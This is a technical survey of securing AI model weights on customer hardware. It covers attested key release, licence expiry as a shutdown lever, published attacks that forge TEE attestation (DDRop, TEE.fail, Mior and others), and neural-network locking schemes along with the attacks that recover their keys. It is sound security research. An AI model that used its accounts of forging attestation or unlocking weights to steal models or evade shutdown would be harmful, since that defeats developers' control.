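6. If every check passes, the server encrypts $k$ with $p$ and sends the result. Engineers call this wrapping the key.
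7. The program unwraps $k$ with the private half of the pair, which never leaves the protected area. It decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPU and starts answering requests.

The fingerprint stops the customer from altering the program to save the weights to disk, because the altered program would have a different fingerprint. Putting $p$ inside the signed report protects against someone passing on a genuine report from another machine, because only that machine could open the wrapped key they received.

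A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the approved version has an export function or an exploitable bug, the weights can leak even if every check passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to read the serving program's source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. This is possible because the program is a generic loader that contains no secrets and can serve many models.

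The key server can run in several places, each with a weakness. A cloud provider's key service is convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A server on the developer's own machines avoids that, but the developer has to build it securely and make sure it checks reports correctly. The server can also run inside the trusted execution environment on the machine that runs the model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the strictest security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND effectively require this, because the key then never leaves that environment.

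### Shutting a model down by withholding the key

A developer can set its key server to reject all further requests for the key. Copies that haven't started yet then can't start, but a running copy already has its decrypted weights in the GPU's memory and can keep working without the key server until the machine restarts. A restart clears the memory, so the program has to request the key again. A server can run for months without restarting, and an owner who knows the key server will reject the request has good reason to delay a restart.

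To stop a running copy sooner, the developer can build into the serving program a licence that expires unless the key server renews it. The customer cannot remove the licence check beforehand, because the edited program would fail the fingerprint test and never receive the key. Nor can the customer edit the program after it starts, as long as the processor actually protects its memory. When the licence expires, the program should erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because it can keep running without the key once the weights are in memory.

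For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a serving program needs to decrypt the weights. This gives a thief fewer chances to misuse the server, but a server that is usually offline cannot renew licences every hour. A developer could have a separate service issue the renewals, so that the key server could stay offline.

The same difficulty arises on a machine with no outside connection. In April 2025 Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on customers' own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, using Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their confidential computing features. One version of that product is air-gapped, meaning cut off from the internet. Such a machine cannot send the developer a renewal request to approve or refuse, so either someone has to carry in each renewal by hand or a key server on the premises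 has to enforce an expiry date set in advance. Nvidia's procedure puts the key server on the customer's premises. If the customer can change that server's policy, the developer cannot shut the model off.

Developers also need to remove old versions of the serving program from the approved list. If someone finds a flaw in a version that is still approved, a customer can run that version on purpose, let it receive the key, and use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", where "enclave" means the protected area.

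### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption takes time, and few customers would buy a system that halved a model's speed. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in the newer Blackwell generation.

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, which have to encrypt everything that passes between them. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, but the machine sends them to the GPU only once, when the program starts. After that, inference mainly moves prompts and answers, which are tiny by comparison. Inside the GPU, the numbers are unencrypted, so the multiplications run at nearly full speed.

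Zhu and colleagues benchmarked the H100 in 2024 and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical chatbot queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) similarly reports that Hopper GPUs run inference at close to normal speed when it is mostly computation, but slow down on work that mostly transfers data. A server that keeps moving parts of a model or its working data in and out of the GPU would therefore slow down by more than 7%.

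Nvidia limits the slowdown partly by leaving the weights unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that decrypting the weights at every step would be far too slow, so the chip only controls which programs may read that memory. Having the memory inside the same package as the GPU reduces the risk, because an attacker cannot simply unplug a module and put a listening device in its place.

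A large model is harder to protect because it needs several GPUs working together. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the link to the main processor. But the machine's owner still runs the software that manages the switches between the GPUs, and *The Serialized Bridge* notes that the signed reports for Nvidia's B300 systems cannot yet cover that software or the routes it sets up. The developer has to trust both without proof, although the encryption on the links should limit what a badly configured switch could reveal.

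### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

If each developer built its own key server and policy, a customer running models from several developers would have to support them all. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a proposed common format, the Weight Custody Manifest, with a specification, a software kit and a set of tests. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer", unlike existing products, which guard customers against the model.

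The manifest is a document that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies the model and lists the approved serving programs and the evidence a machine must supply. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key server, both sign it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Siddique, explains the procedure, which follows the steps above, including the fresh random number and the key wrapped for one particular run of the program.

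The manifest also requires a serving program to renew its permission at the agreed interval, and to stop answering and wipe the key if the permission lapses. Siddique acknowledges that the specification cannot enforce this by itself. Whoever installs the system has to connect the rule to the program that serves the model and find a suitable clock. Even if a Python program records its permission as expired, the key may still be in memory.

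The test results are weaker evidence that this works on real chips than they appear. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but the public tests do not use such hardware. Pogorelec found that the demonstration runs the key server and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests pass, but they check the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the GPU's cryptography. Siddique describes the run as a self-test, not an independent certification.

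OPAQUE also acknowledges a problem that no improvement to the manifest can fix. The key server accepts a report because it is signed with a genuine chip's key, so an attacker who has extracted that key can forge a report with a valid signature.

### Attacks on the protected memory

In 2025 academic researchers showed that extracting such a key was much cheaper than people had assumed. Most of their attacks begin at the server's main memory, which sits on removable modules. Someone who can open the case can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and the processor. The data passing through it are encrypted, but both Intel and AMD had weakened the encryption's guarantees to protect very large memories.

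In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness in Intel's design to the move from personal computers to servers. Intel's older design protected up to 512 megabytes of memory and could detect tampering. To protect up to a terabyte, the server design dropped tamper detection and switched to encryption in which the same data always produce the same scrambled text. An eavesdropper can recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they stand for.

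Two attacks exploited this repetition. WireTap recovered the key that signs reports for SGX, an Intel trusted execution environment, on servers with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the parts cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail then extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. It obtained signing keys from fully updated machines, including those used to sign reports for TDX, Intel's protection for whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server). It also extracted secret keys from a program running under SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX.

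Battering RAM's interposer instead sent the processor's reads and writes to the wrong places in memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, put the cost of the device at under 50 euros. It worked only on DDR4 memory, and the redesigned commands in DDR5 make the same trick impractical.

In September 2026 another team, including several of the same researchers, found a way round that. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer they built that makes chosen writes to DDR5 memory disappear. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. Someone who controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026)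 calls it the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5.

On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used lost writes to change the recorded fingerprint of a virtual machine they controlled. Intel's firmware then signed a report that identified their machine as a trusted one. A key server following the steps above would have sent their machine the key.

Two other attacks from 2026 need no device. In *Mior* (2026), someone who controls an AMD server's software interferes with the processor's start-up so that some memory protections never switch on. The attacker can then read protected virtual machines and forge reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover protected data from traces left in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. AMD has listed that flaw in the public register of security vulnerabilities. The Hacker News reported on both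 attacks in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost of parts | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access | Under 50 euros (KU Leuven) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access | Under $1,000 (SecurityWeek) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access | Under $1,000 (Chuang and colleagues) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
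| DDRop, 2026 | Control of the server's software and one brief visit | $159 (De Meulemeester and colleagues) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the server's software | None (*Mior*) | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Skyfall, 2026 | Privileged software on the server | None (*SKYFALL*) | AMD SEV-SNP |

These prices leave out the skill involved. De Meulemeester and colleagues exclude research and assembly from their $159 figure, and the first team to attempt such an attack needs far more of both than the next. However, later attackers can use the designs and firmware that De Meulemeester and colleagues have published.

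None of the physical attacks reached the GPU's memory, where the weights are. But an attacker who can forge the main processor's report doesn't need to reach it, because the key server will send the key to whatever machine the report describes. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. Their targets were a tool for programmers' notebooks and a chat interface, not a developer's locked weights, but a key server for weights relies on much the same evidence.

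### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD did not dispute the 2025 results, but both replied that their products were never meant to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it would not issue a vulnerability notice. It recommended a stricter memory mode, available on its newer server processors, for added protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures.

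Current chips may have no complete fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption built into its existing processors. The stricter mode stops a DDRop attacker from tampering with somebody else's virtual machine, but not from forging the fingerprint of their own, which they would need to do to obtain a model's key.

The makers' position is reasonable for a model in a large cloud company's data centre, where guards, cameras and locked cages keep most people away from the servers and the company has a reputation to lose. It is much less reassuring when the model runs on the premises of a customer the developer is worried about. That customer owns the building and can have an engineer open a server unnoticed. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that even cloud servers are exposed to technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access.

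Chuang and colleagues suggest responding with a key server that either demands proof that a machine is in a secure data centre or accepts only individual processors known to be in one. Some blockchain services that had relied on trusted execution environments run by strangers are already doing this. It would work for an AI developer too, but they would again be trusting the people who guard the building.

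Proving a location is also harder than proving what software is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could silently divert a connection secured by attestation from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The wrapped key in step 6 should be safer because only the holder of the matching private key can open it, but it could still go to a genuine chip in the wrong building.

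### Distant thieves and determined owners

Encryption still protects the weights well against someone who copies the file from a storage system but has no approved machine. This is probably the most common way to steal a model remotely, and the thief gets nothing usable as long as the key server is secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep the encrypted file for years in the hope that the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption.

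A remote intruder who takes over the customer's server should also fail, because the protected area excludes the server's operating system. Mior and Skyfall are exceptions. If AMD can fix such flaws with updates, a key server can refuse machines that lack them, as long as an outdated machine cannot also forge its version number. New flaws of this kind will surely be found, so the protection depends on how quickly developers tighten their policies. It is still worth having, because most intruders will not have an unpublished attack on the processor.

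The protection is weak against a determined owner. Confidential computing aims to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", according to an industry definition quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. But a leading model costs far more to train than any of these attacks costs to carry out, and an owner needs to succeed only once to get a copy that can't be stopped by refusing renewal.

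Most customers, though, are companies that have contracts and auditors and don't want to commit a crime. If one of them is slow to act on a shutdown request, or thinks the request is mistaken, the model will still stop running when its licence expires. To get around the lock, the company would have to plan ahead, hire specialists and tamper with its own servers. This would be a modest effort for a foreign intelligence service that had bought the machines through a front company.

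### The chip maker's keys and the developer's other copies

Even a perfect chip would leave the developer dependent on the chip's manufacturer. A key server can verify that a processor is genuine only because the manufacturer has vouched for the processor's signing key, and the manufacturer does this for all its chips using one or a few root keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's system requires trust in the company's own hierarchy of keys. Someone who stole a root key, or a government that forced the manufacturer to use it, could make any computer look like an approved chip.

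The manufacturer also gains some power over other companies' models. If it revokes a chip's certificate, key servers that check for revocation will stop releasing keys to that chip, even if the developer objects. Revocation is useful when researchers report a stolen signing key, provided someone can tell which chip the key came from. A licence for the whole chip would give the manufacturer more power, since losing it would stop the chip from running any program.

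The lock also protects only the copies that the developer has encrypted. Training normally happens outside a trusted execution environment, so an unprotected version of the weights exists before the first encrypted one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unprotected version once the encrypted one is ready, or doing the final training inside a protected area from the start. Destroying every unprotected copy is hard for a developer that also serves the model from its own data centres, fine-tunes it for new products and keeps backups. A thief will look for the easiest copy to take, and can steal a forgotten, unencrypted backup from an ordinary disk without an interposer.

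## Neural networks altered to work only on one device

A developer that releases a model's key only to chips that have proved their identity needs a server and a trusted execution environment with enough memory for the model. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) review the security of AI on small devices such as drones, cameras and medical sensors. They note that trusted execution environments on these devices usually have little memory, so most designs run only part of a model inside them.

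Since 2020, researchers have tried a lighter approach: altering the network itself. The file then doesn't need to be protected from copying, because the network should give wrong answers or run badly on other devices. People call this model locking, but the term also has a newer, unrelated use. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a lock that makes an open-weight model expensive to retrain but doesn't reduce the range of hardware it can run on.

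### Networks built around a secret key

An early design is HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network, from Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. A neuron in an ordinary network multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$. Typically it passes the total on if it is positive, and passes on zero if it is not. HPNN gives some neurons a key bit $K$, which is 0 or 1, and replaces the total with

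$$z=(-1)^{K}(w\cdot x+b).$$

Where $K$ is 1, the sign flips, so the neuron is active when it would otherwise have been inactive. The developer trains the network with the flips in place, publishes the weights and sells chips that store the key. Chakraborty and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by 73% to 80% without the key.

Four years later, a team at Northwestern University worked out the key without reading it from the chip. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the published weights and one licensed device. To find a key bit, the attacker calculates an input for which the neuron's total is exactly zero. Flipping the sign of zero changes nothing, so the attacker can do this without knowing the bit. The attacker then alters the input very slightly, so that $w\cdot x+b$ rises for this neuron while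 the other totals in its layer stay the same. If the device's output changes, the neuron is active and $K$ is 0. If the output changes only when the total falls, $K$ is 1. The attacker goes through the network layer by layer and uses training to estimate any bits that this method cannot find.

The attack recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. The quickest test, on a small network with 32 key bits, took 0.18 seconds and 156 queries to the device. The slowest took just under two hours. On larger networks, a thief might not need the key. Random wrong keys lowered the accuracy of an image-recognition transformer with 196 key bits only from 98.9% to 98.0%, presumably because the flips affected so little of the network.

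Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypted every weight instead. Each weight $w_i$ becomes

$$w_i'=S[w_i\oplus k_i],$$

where $k_i$ is a number derived from one master key, $\oplus$ flips each bit of the weight where $k_i$ has a 1, and $S$ is a fixed substitution table. With a wrong key the network guessed at random, and retraining it on 10% of the original data did not help. The same attack restores an HPNN network to 79% accuracy on one set of test images and 82% on another.

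Deep-Lock decrypts the weights for every query, so the unlocked network does not stay in memory where someone could copy it. The decryption caused little delay in two small networks but a noticeable delay in the largest, which had 1.25 million weights. A language model with eight billion weights has more than 6,000 times as many. Alam and colleagues expect dedicated circuits to reduce the delay, but they measured it only in software.

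### Soft locks: making a stolen model slow or inaccurate

HPNN and Deep-Lock both rely on hardware that keeps a key secret. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, investigated whether the differences between ordinary chips could be used instead. They aim to make a stolen model inconvenient to use for a thief who has the model's file but no authorised device. They do not try to stop someone who owns an authorised device, and they write that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security".

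Clifford and colleagues describe a soft lock, which leaves a stolen model running, but slower or less accurately. It exploits two techniques that developers use to run models more efficiently. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero so that a chip can skip them, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Chips differ in which techniques they support. Only two of the ten accelerators listed in the paper can calculate with four-bit integers.

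To make the lock, the developer trains a finished model a little further. Training reduces a number called the loss, which in this case is

$$L_{\text{lock}}=L(f_a(x),y)+\lambda\bigl(\epsilon-L(f_u(x),y)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer, and $f_a$ and $f_u$ are the authorised and unauthorised forms of the same network, for example with and without all its weights. The error, $L$, is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The first term is therefore ordinary training for the authorised form. The second term is smallest when the unauthorised form's error equals a chosen target, $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

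Clifford and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=5$. A network that guesses evenly among ten categories has an error of $\ln 10$, about 2.3. A target of 5 therefore trains the unauthorised form to do worse than random guessing, giving the right answer a probability below 1%.

They tested the locks mostly on image-recognition networks. These are the results for ResNet18, which has about eleven million weights:

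| Authorised form | Unauthorised form | Accuracy, authorised | Accuracy, unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5% of weights pruned | 89% | 22% |
| All weights | 50% of weights pruned | 93% | 10% |
| 32-bit numbers | 8-bit MiniFloat | 90% | 25% |
| 16-bit MiniFloat | 8-bit integers (Int8) | 90% | 18% |
| 8-bit integers (Int8) | 8-bit MiniFloat | 47% | 41% |

The pruning figures are for CIFAR10, a standard collection of pictures in ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. Pruning half the weights lowered the locked network's accuracy by 83 percentage points and an unlocked network's by only six, so the lock caused nearly all of the damage.

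The lock did not work in every test. BERT, a small language model, lost 53 points on a test of grammatical judgement when pruned by half, but it lost just as much without the lock. The lock also failed to separate two eight-bit formats, Int8 and MiniFloat, a compact format for fractional numbers. At eight bits, the two were too similar for the training to separate them. The lock halved the legitimate model's accuracy and lowered the unauthorised model's by only six points more.

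Even a lock that works as designed may not restrict the model to particular chips. In the pruning tests, the authorised form was the complete network, so a thief could run it with no loss of performance on any graphics card large enough to hold it. The thief might also prune the network to a different level, because a lock set at 50% pruning spoils the network only near that level. Clifford and colleagues recommend setting the lock at 5%, which spoiled the network at every level of pruning that would have reduced the computing resources needed to run it.

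A thief who has suitable data can also retrain the network. When the lock was set at 50%, about five passes through the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy. Locks at 5% and 25% were more resistant, and retraining did not restore the network to the accuracy of an unlocked one. An easier attack, which needs no data, is to add small random changes to all the weights. This sometimes restored much of the accuracy, apparently because the locked state can depend on a very precise combination of weights, but in other tests it restored almost none.

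A thief whose chip doesn't support the authorised form can emulate it, but the model runs more slowly. Clifford and colleagues measured this slowdown on one graphics card with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. They compared the card's built-in support for two such forms with emulation in ordinary arithmetic. Emulating pruned weights cut the speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens (word fragments) per second, and emulating eight-bit integers cut it from 3,505 to 1,865, a slowdown of about 1.9 times in both cases. They used OPT-2.7B only for timing, and the models they locked were much smaller.

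If a stolen model cost twice as much to run, a business that sells millions of answers might give up on it, but someone who wanted it for a cyberattack would not.

### Fingerprints of a chip

A hard lock is meant to make the model no more accurate than guessing on an unauthorised device. The developer scrambles the weights using a number derived from the authorised device, called its fingerprint. Each time the device loads the model, it measures its own fingerprint and uses it to restore the weights. Clifford and colleagues examined three sources for the fingerprint.

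The clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles that a graphics chip takes to perform a fixed series of additions, written as five hexadecimal digits. It identifies the chip's design rather than the individual chip. For example, the RTX 3090 gaming card and the RTX A6000 workstation card both gave 4b85a. On two older cards, the count varied slightly from run to run.

The finite-precision fingerprint comes from rounding errors. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders. Clifford and colleagues ran one input through a small network in batches of various sizes, recorded the discrepancies between the outputs, and condensed them into a 256-bit number.

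That number is easier to guess than its length suggests, because it can take only as many values as there are combinations of chip and software. The table published by Clifford and colleagues covers 17 models of graphics card under various software versions and contains just 27 different fingerprints. The number also changes when the owner updates the software. On the RTX A6000, it changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1 of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, so the model would stop working for an honest customer who installed that update. They suggest allowing some tolerance, but a more tolerant lock accepts more chips and is easier to open by guessing.

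The strongest fingerprint uses a physically unclonable function, or PUF, a measurable quirk of manufacture that nobody can reproduce on purpose. A common PUF is the state of SRAM, a type of fast memory, when the power comes on. Each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on microscopic differences between its parts. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time a given chip is turned on. Clifford and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the pattern changes between readings, so the device needs an error-correcting method to get the same number each time. The pattern can supply more than 256 unpredictable bits.

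*RBNN* (2021) proposed using this pattern for cheap mobile devices that have no secure storage for a key such as HPNN's. On Nvidia's graphics chips, however, a program cannot simply read the memory's initial state. In a 2025 poster, Clifford and colleagues note that the firmware support their SRAM method needs is missing. They tested hard locks on ResNet18, but without a working SRAM fingerprint.

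### How long it takes to guess the fingerprint

If the weights are scrambled in the obvious way, by encrypting them with the standard cipher AES using the fingerprint as the key, a thief can easily rule out wrong fingerprints without running the network. Decrypting with a wrong fingerprint produces random numbers, which do not cluster around zero in a bell-shaped curve as a real network's weights do.

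Clifford and colleagues tried two ways to make wrong guesses harder to recognise. One uses the fingerprint to shuffle the order of the weights without changing their values. Because every order contains the same values, a thief can't use a statistical test to identify the correct one and has to run the network to find out whether it works.

The other is to flatten the bell curve before encrypting. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula

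$$Y=\Phi\!\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

turns each weight $X$ into a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, so $Y$ is the fraction of weights smaller than $X$. Correct and incorrect decryptions then both look random, and reversing the formula turns either of them into a plausible bell curve. Real networks contain a few extreme weights that spoil this. They end up so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds them off, and they come back as infinity. Clifford and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a lookup table based on the network's actual weights.

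All three methods kept ResNet18's accuracy at 95.4% with the right fingerprint and reduced it to 10% with a wrong one. Testing one guess took 0.3 seconds of processor time with plain AES, 1.3 with the flattened version and 2.7 with shuffling.

A clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, so there are at most $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possibilities. Trying them all would take one processor core about four days with plain AES, 16 with flattening and 33 with shuffling. A thief who rented a thousand cores would finish within an hour in all three cases. Each guess takes longer with a bigger network, but a million guesses would still be manageable for anyone able to steal a valuable model.

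The thief also doesn't really need to guess. A clock fingerprint is the same for a whole family of chips, so anyone who buys one of these cards can measure it and post the result online. The unlocking program would then accept the posted value on any computer, as it would a faked serial number. Clifford and colleagues' paper already lists the values for about twenty cards.

A secret 256-bit number, by contrast, has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and a billion computers that each tested a billion values per second would need around $10^{51}$ years to try them all. But a fingerprint's length helps only if it is also unpredictable and stays inside the device. Of the three fingerprints, only the SRAM pattern could meet both conditions.

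Whichever fingerprint is used, the authorised device restores the weights when it loads the model and then keeps them in ordinary memory. An owner who controls the software can copy them from there, which takes far less effort than defeating the protected memory of a server chip.

### Locking a large language model

Large language models are hard to damage. In one study, deleting a quarter of the layers of Llama2-13B made it only slightly worse, so flipping a few random neurons, as HPNN does, would hardly matter. However, these models depend heavily on a few unusually large values, called outliers. Suppressing six of them in another Llama model did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

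The Northwestern team that broke HPNN used these outliers in a lock of its own, described by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*. It alters one early block of a finished model and needs no retraining. They begin by selecting the neurons that contribute most to the outliers, and the chip then shuffles the outputs of those neurons according to a secret key. Leaving out a preliminary reordering step, a standard block computes

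$$Y=\sigma(XW_{\text{up}})\,R\,K\,\bigl(K^{\top}R^{\top}W_{\text{down}}\bigr),$$

where $X$ is the input, $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are the block's two tables of weights, and $\sigma$ is the step that decides how active each neuron is. $K$ is the secret shuffle. $R$ is a rotation that spreads the outliers evenly over all the selected neurons, because otherwise an attacker could get most of the benefit by finding the right places for just a few. The developer multiplies out the part in brackets beforehand and publishes only the result. On the right chip, $R$ and $K$ cancel against their reversed versions in the brackets, and the model behaves as it did originally. On another chip the shuffle is missing or wrong.

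A small network of switches next to the chip's multiplication circuits performs the shuffle in groups of 16 values. Each group needs 56 switches, and each switch uses one key bit, so a key of 7,168 bits covers 2,048 neurons. The shuffle adds less than 0.1% to the calculation. The published weights stay in their altered form, so no unlocked file appears in memory.

Li and colleagues tested this on four language models with four to eight billion weights. Wrong keys made all four unusable, while wrong keys under HPNN's method weakened them only slightly in most tests. Li and colleagues then attacked their own lock with programs that gradually adjust a guessed key to make the model's answers match those of a licensed copy. At best, the programs put 86% of the neurons back in the right place when the key covered 256 neurons, and 38% when it covered 8,192. When the researchers replaced the shuffle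 with HPNN-style sign flips, the attack recovered every key bit for one of the models.

These results are more encouraging than those for earlier locks, but each attack ran for no more than two hours on a single graphics card. A competitor or an intelligence service could use thousands of times more computing power. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could train a replacement for the locked block by imitating its behaviour. Their tests also used an ordinary graphics card, not a chip with the switches built in.

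The design has to prevent the chip's owner from running their own programs through the switches. Otherwise the owner could send in the numbers 1 to 16 and work out the shuffle from the order they come out in. Li and colleagues assume that the chip rejects unauthorised models, so the design would need something like secure boot as well as a hidden key.

A dishonest manufacturer could misuse this type of lock. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, searched for wrong keys that cause errors only on inputs the attacker chooses. On their largest test chip design, one such key reduced accuracy by 74% for the chosen category and by 1.7% on average for the others. A face-recognition device activated with such a key would seem to work normally while misidentifying one person.

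### Protecting only part of the network

Another way to save effort is to encrypt a few important layers and leave the rest readable. Bang and Lee did this with a trusted platform module (TPM) in *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, a poster from December 2025. A TPM is a standard security component, often a separate chip, that can use a key without revealing it and can block the key's use if the device has started with unapproved software.

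Their prototype ran ResNet18 on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a firmware version of the TPM. Encrypting two layers raised the time to load the model and produce a first answer from 100 to 127 milliseconds, but did not slow later answers. When the network was copied to another device, the two layers stayed encrypted and it could not run. But the original device decrypts the layers into ordinary memory, and Bang and Lee concede that anyone with full control of that device's software can read them there.

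A thief without the device might be able to train new layers to replace the missing ones, since most of the training work went into the layers the thief already has. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research centre that developed its own PUF-based lock for industrial machines, found that such attacks on partly encrypted networks were a major threat.

For language models, several designs keep a small part of the calculation in a trusted execution environment and send the heavy multiplications to an ordinary graphics chip. The protected part disguises the weights to hide them from that chip's owner, for example by shuffling and rescaling the columns of a table of weights, or by adding numbers that it can easily subtract from the result. It changes the disguise every few rounds.

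Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that these disguises share a weakness. Companies often build a private model by retraining a public one, and the two stay similar. Shuffling and rescaling a column does not change the proportions between its numbers, so an attacker can match the disguised columns with the public ones. Comparing several disguises of the same weights exposes the added numbers. Retraining with less than 1% of the original data corrects the remaining errors. The attack produced close copies of models with up to 1.5 billion weights, protected by three recently published schemes.

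Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise that reduced the copies to about the quality an attacker could get by querying the model. They tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new defence. The finding may also matter for LLA, because LLA's secret is a shuffle of weights too, and someone who had the public original of a retrained model might be able to match the two. Li and colleagues tested programs that search for the key but not this kind of comparison. A model that a company trained from scratch and never published would not have this problem.

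### Why a locked model can still lack an off-switch

A working lock prevents a stolen file from running on an unauthorised device. This helps with a later shutdown because the developer has to reach only the devices it authorised, but the lock does not give the developer a way to stop them.

A fingerprint lock uses a physical property of the chip as its key, so the developer cannot withdraw it. The same memory pattern will still unlock the model next year, even without an internet connection. A software update that changes a finite-precision fingerprint might stop the model by accident, but the owner can decline the update. HPNN and LLA store the key in the chip, and the developer cannot withdraw that key either unless the maker adds a way to erase it.

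Deep-Lock comes closer to an off-switch because it requires the master key with every query. If the developer's server supplied the key each time, the developer could refuse to send it. As with encrypted weights, though, this works only if the device's owner cannot record the key, and altering the network does not prevent that.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a network whose key is a small block of its own weights. The developer can improve the model by sending authorised users a new block instead of the whole file. The developer could stop sending new blocks to a user it no longer trusted, but that user's old block would still work with the old file.

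*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the idea to governments. It proposes that AI chips encrypt a model's weights during training, so that the developer could not use them outside approved environments until an oversight body granted the key. The body could then veto a release, but it would need another mechanism to withdraw permission after granting the key.

The most extreme kind of binding builds a model's weights into a chip's circuits, so the customer has no file to copy to another machine. The company Taalas makes such chips, each built for a single model. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), they produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a graphics chip. The developer cannot delete the model from the chip, and unless the maker has added a licence check, the model will run for as long as the chip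 has power.

Oesch and colleagues point out that a developer who can withdraw a key can block future updates and keys by doing so, but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. Withdrawing a key can also do harm when the alarm is false, since cutting off a healthy drone in flight or a working heart monitor may be as dangerous as the attack it was meant to stop. The maker therefore has to decide in advance what a device may keep doing when nobody can verify it.

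## Robots, tractors and trains that their makers can disable

A thief can copy the model that steers a robot to any number of computers. Unlike a copied chatbot, which is useful as soon as it runs, the copied robot model does nothing physical until someone connects it to motors, sensors and a frame, which can't be copied like a file. A maker can therefore keep some control without protecting the model, by building a machine that rejects commands from unapproved software.

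Like the lock on a games console, this restricts a machine to chosen software. It doesn't stop a stolen model from controlling another company's robot. But a robot or vehicle does physical harm with its body, which can't move once it's disabled, whatever software is running.

### How a machine checks its commands

A robot or vehicle usually contains several computers. A main one calculates how to move, and smaller controllers beside the motors turn its commands into electric current. If all of them use secure boot, an owner or thief cannot load a program that skips the other checks.

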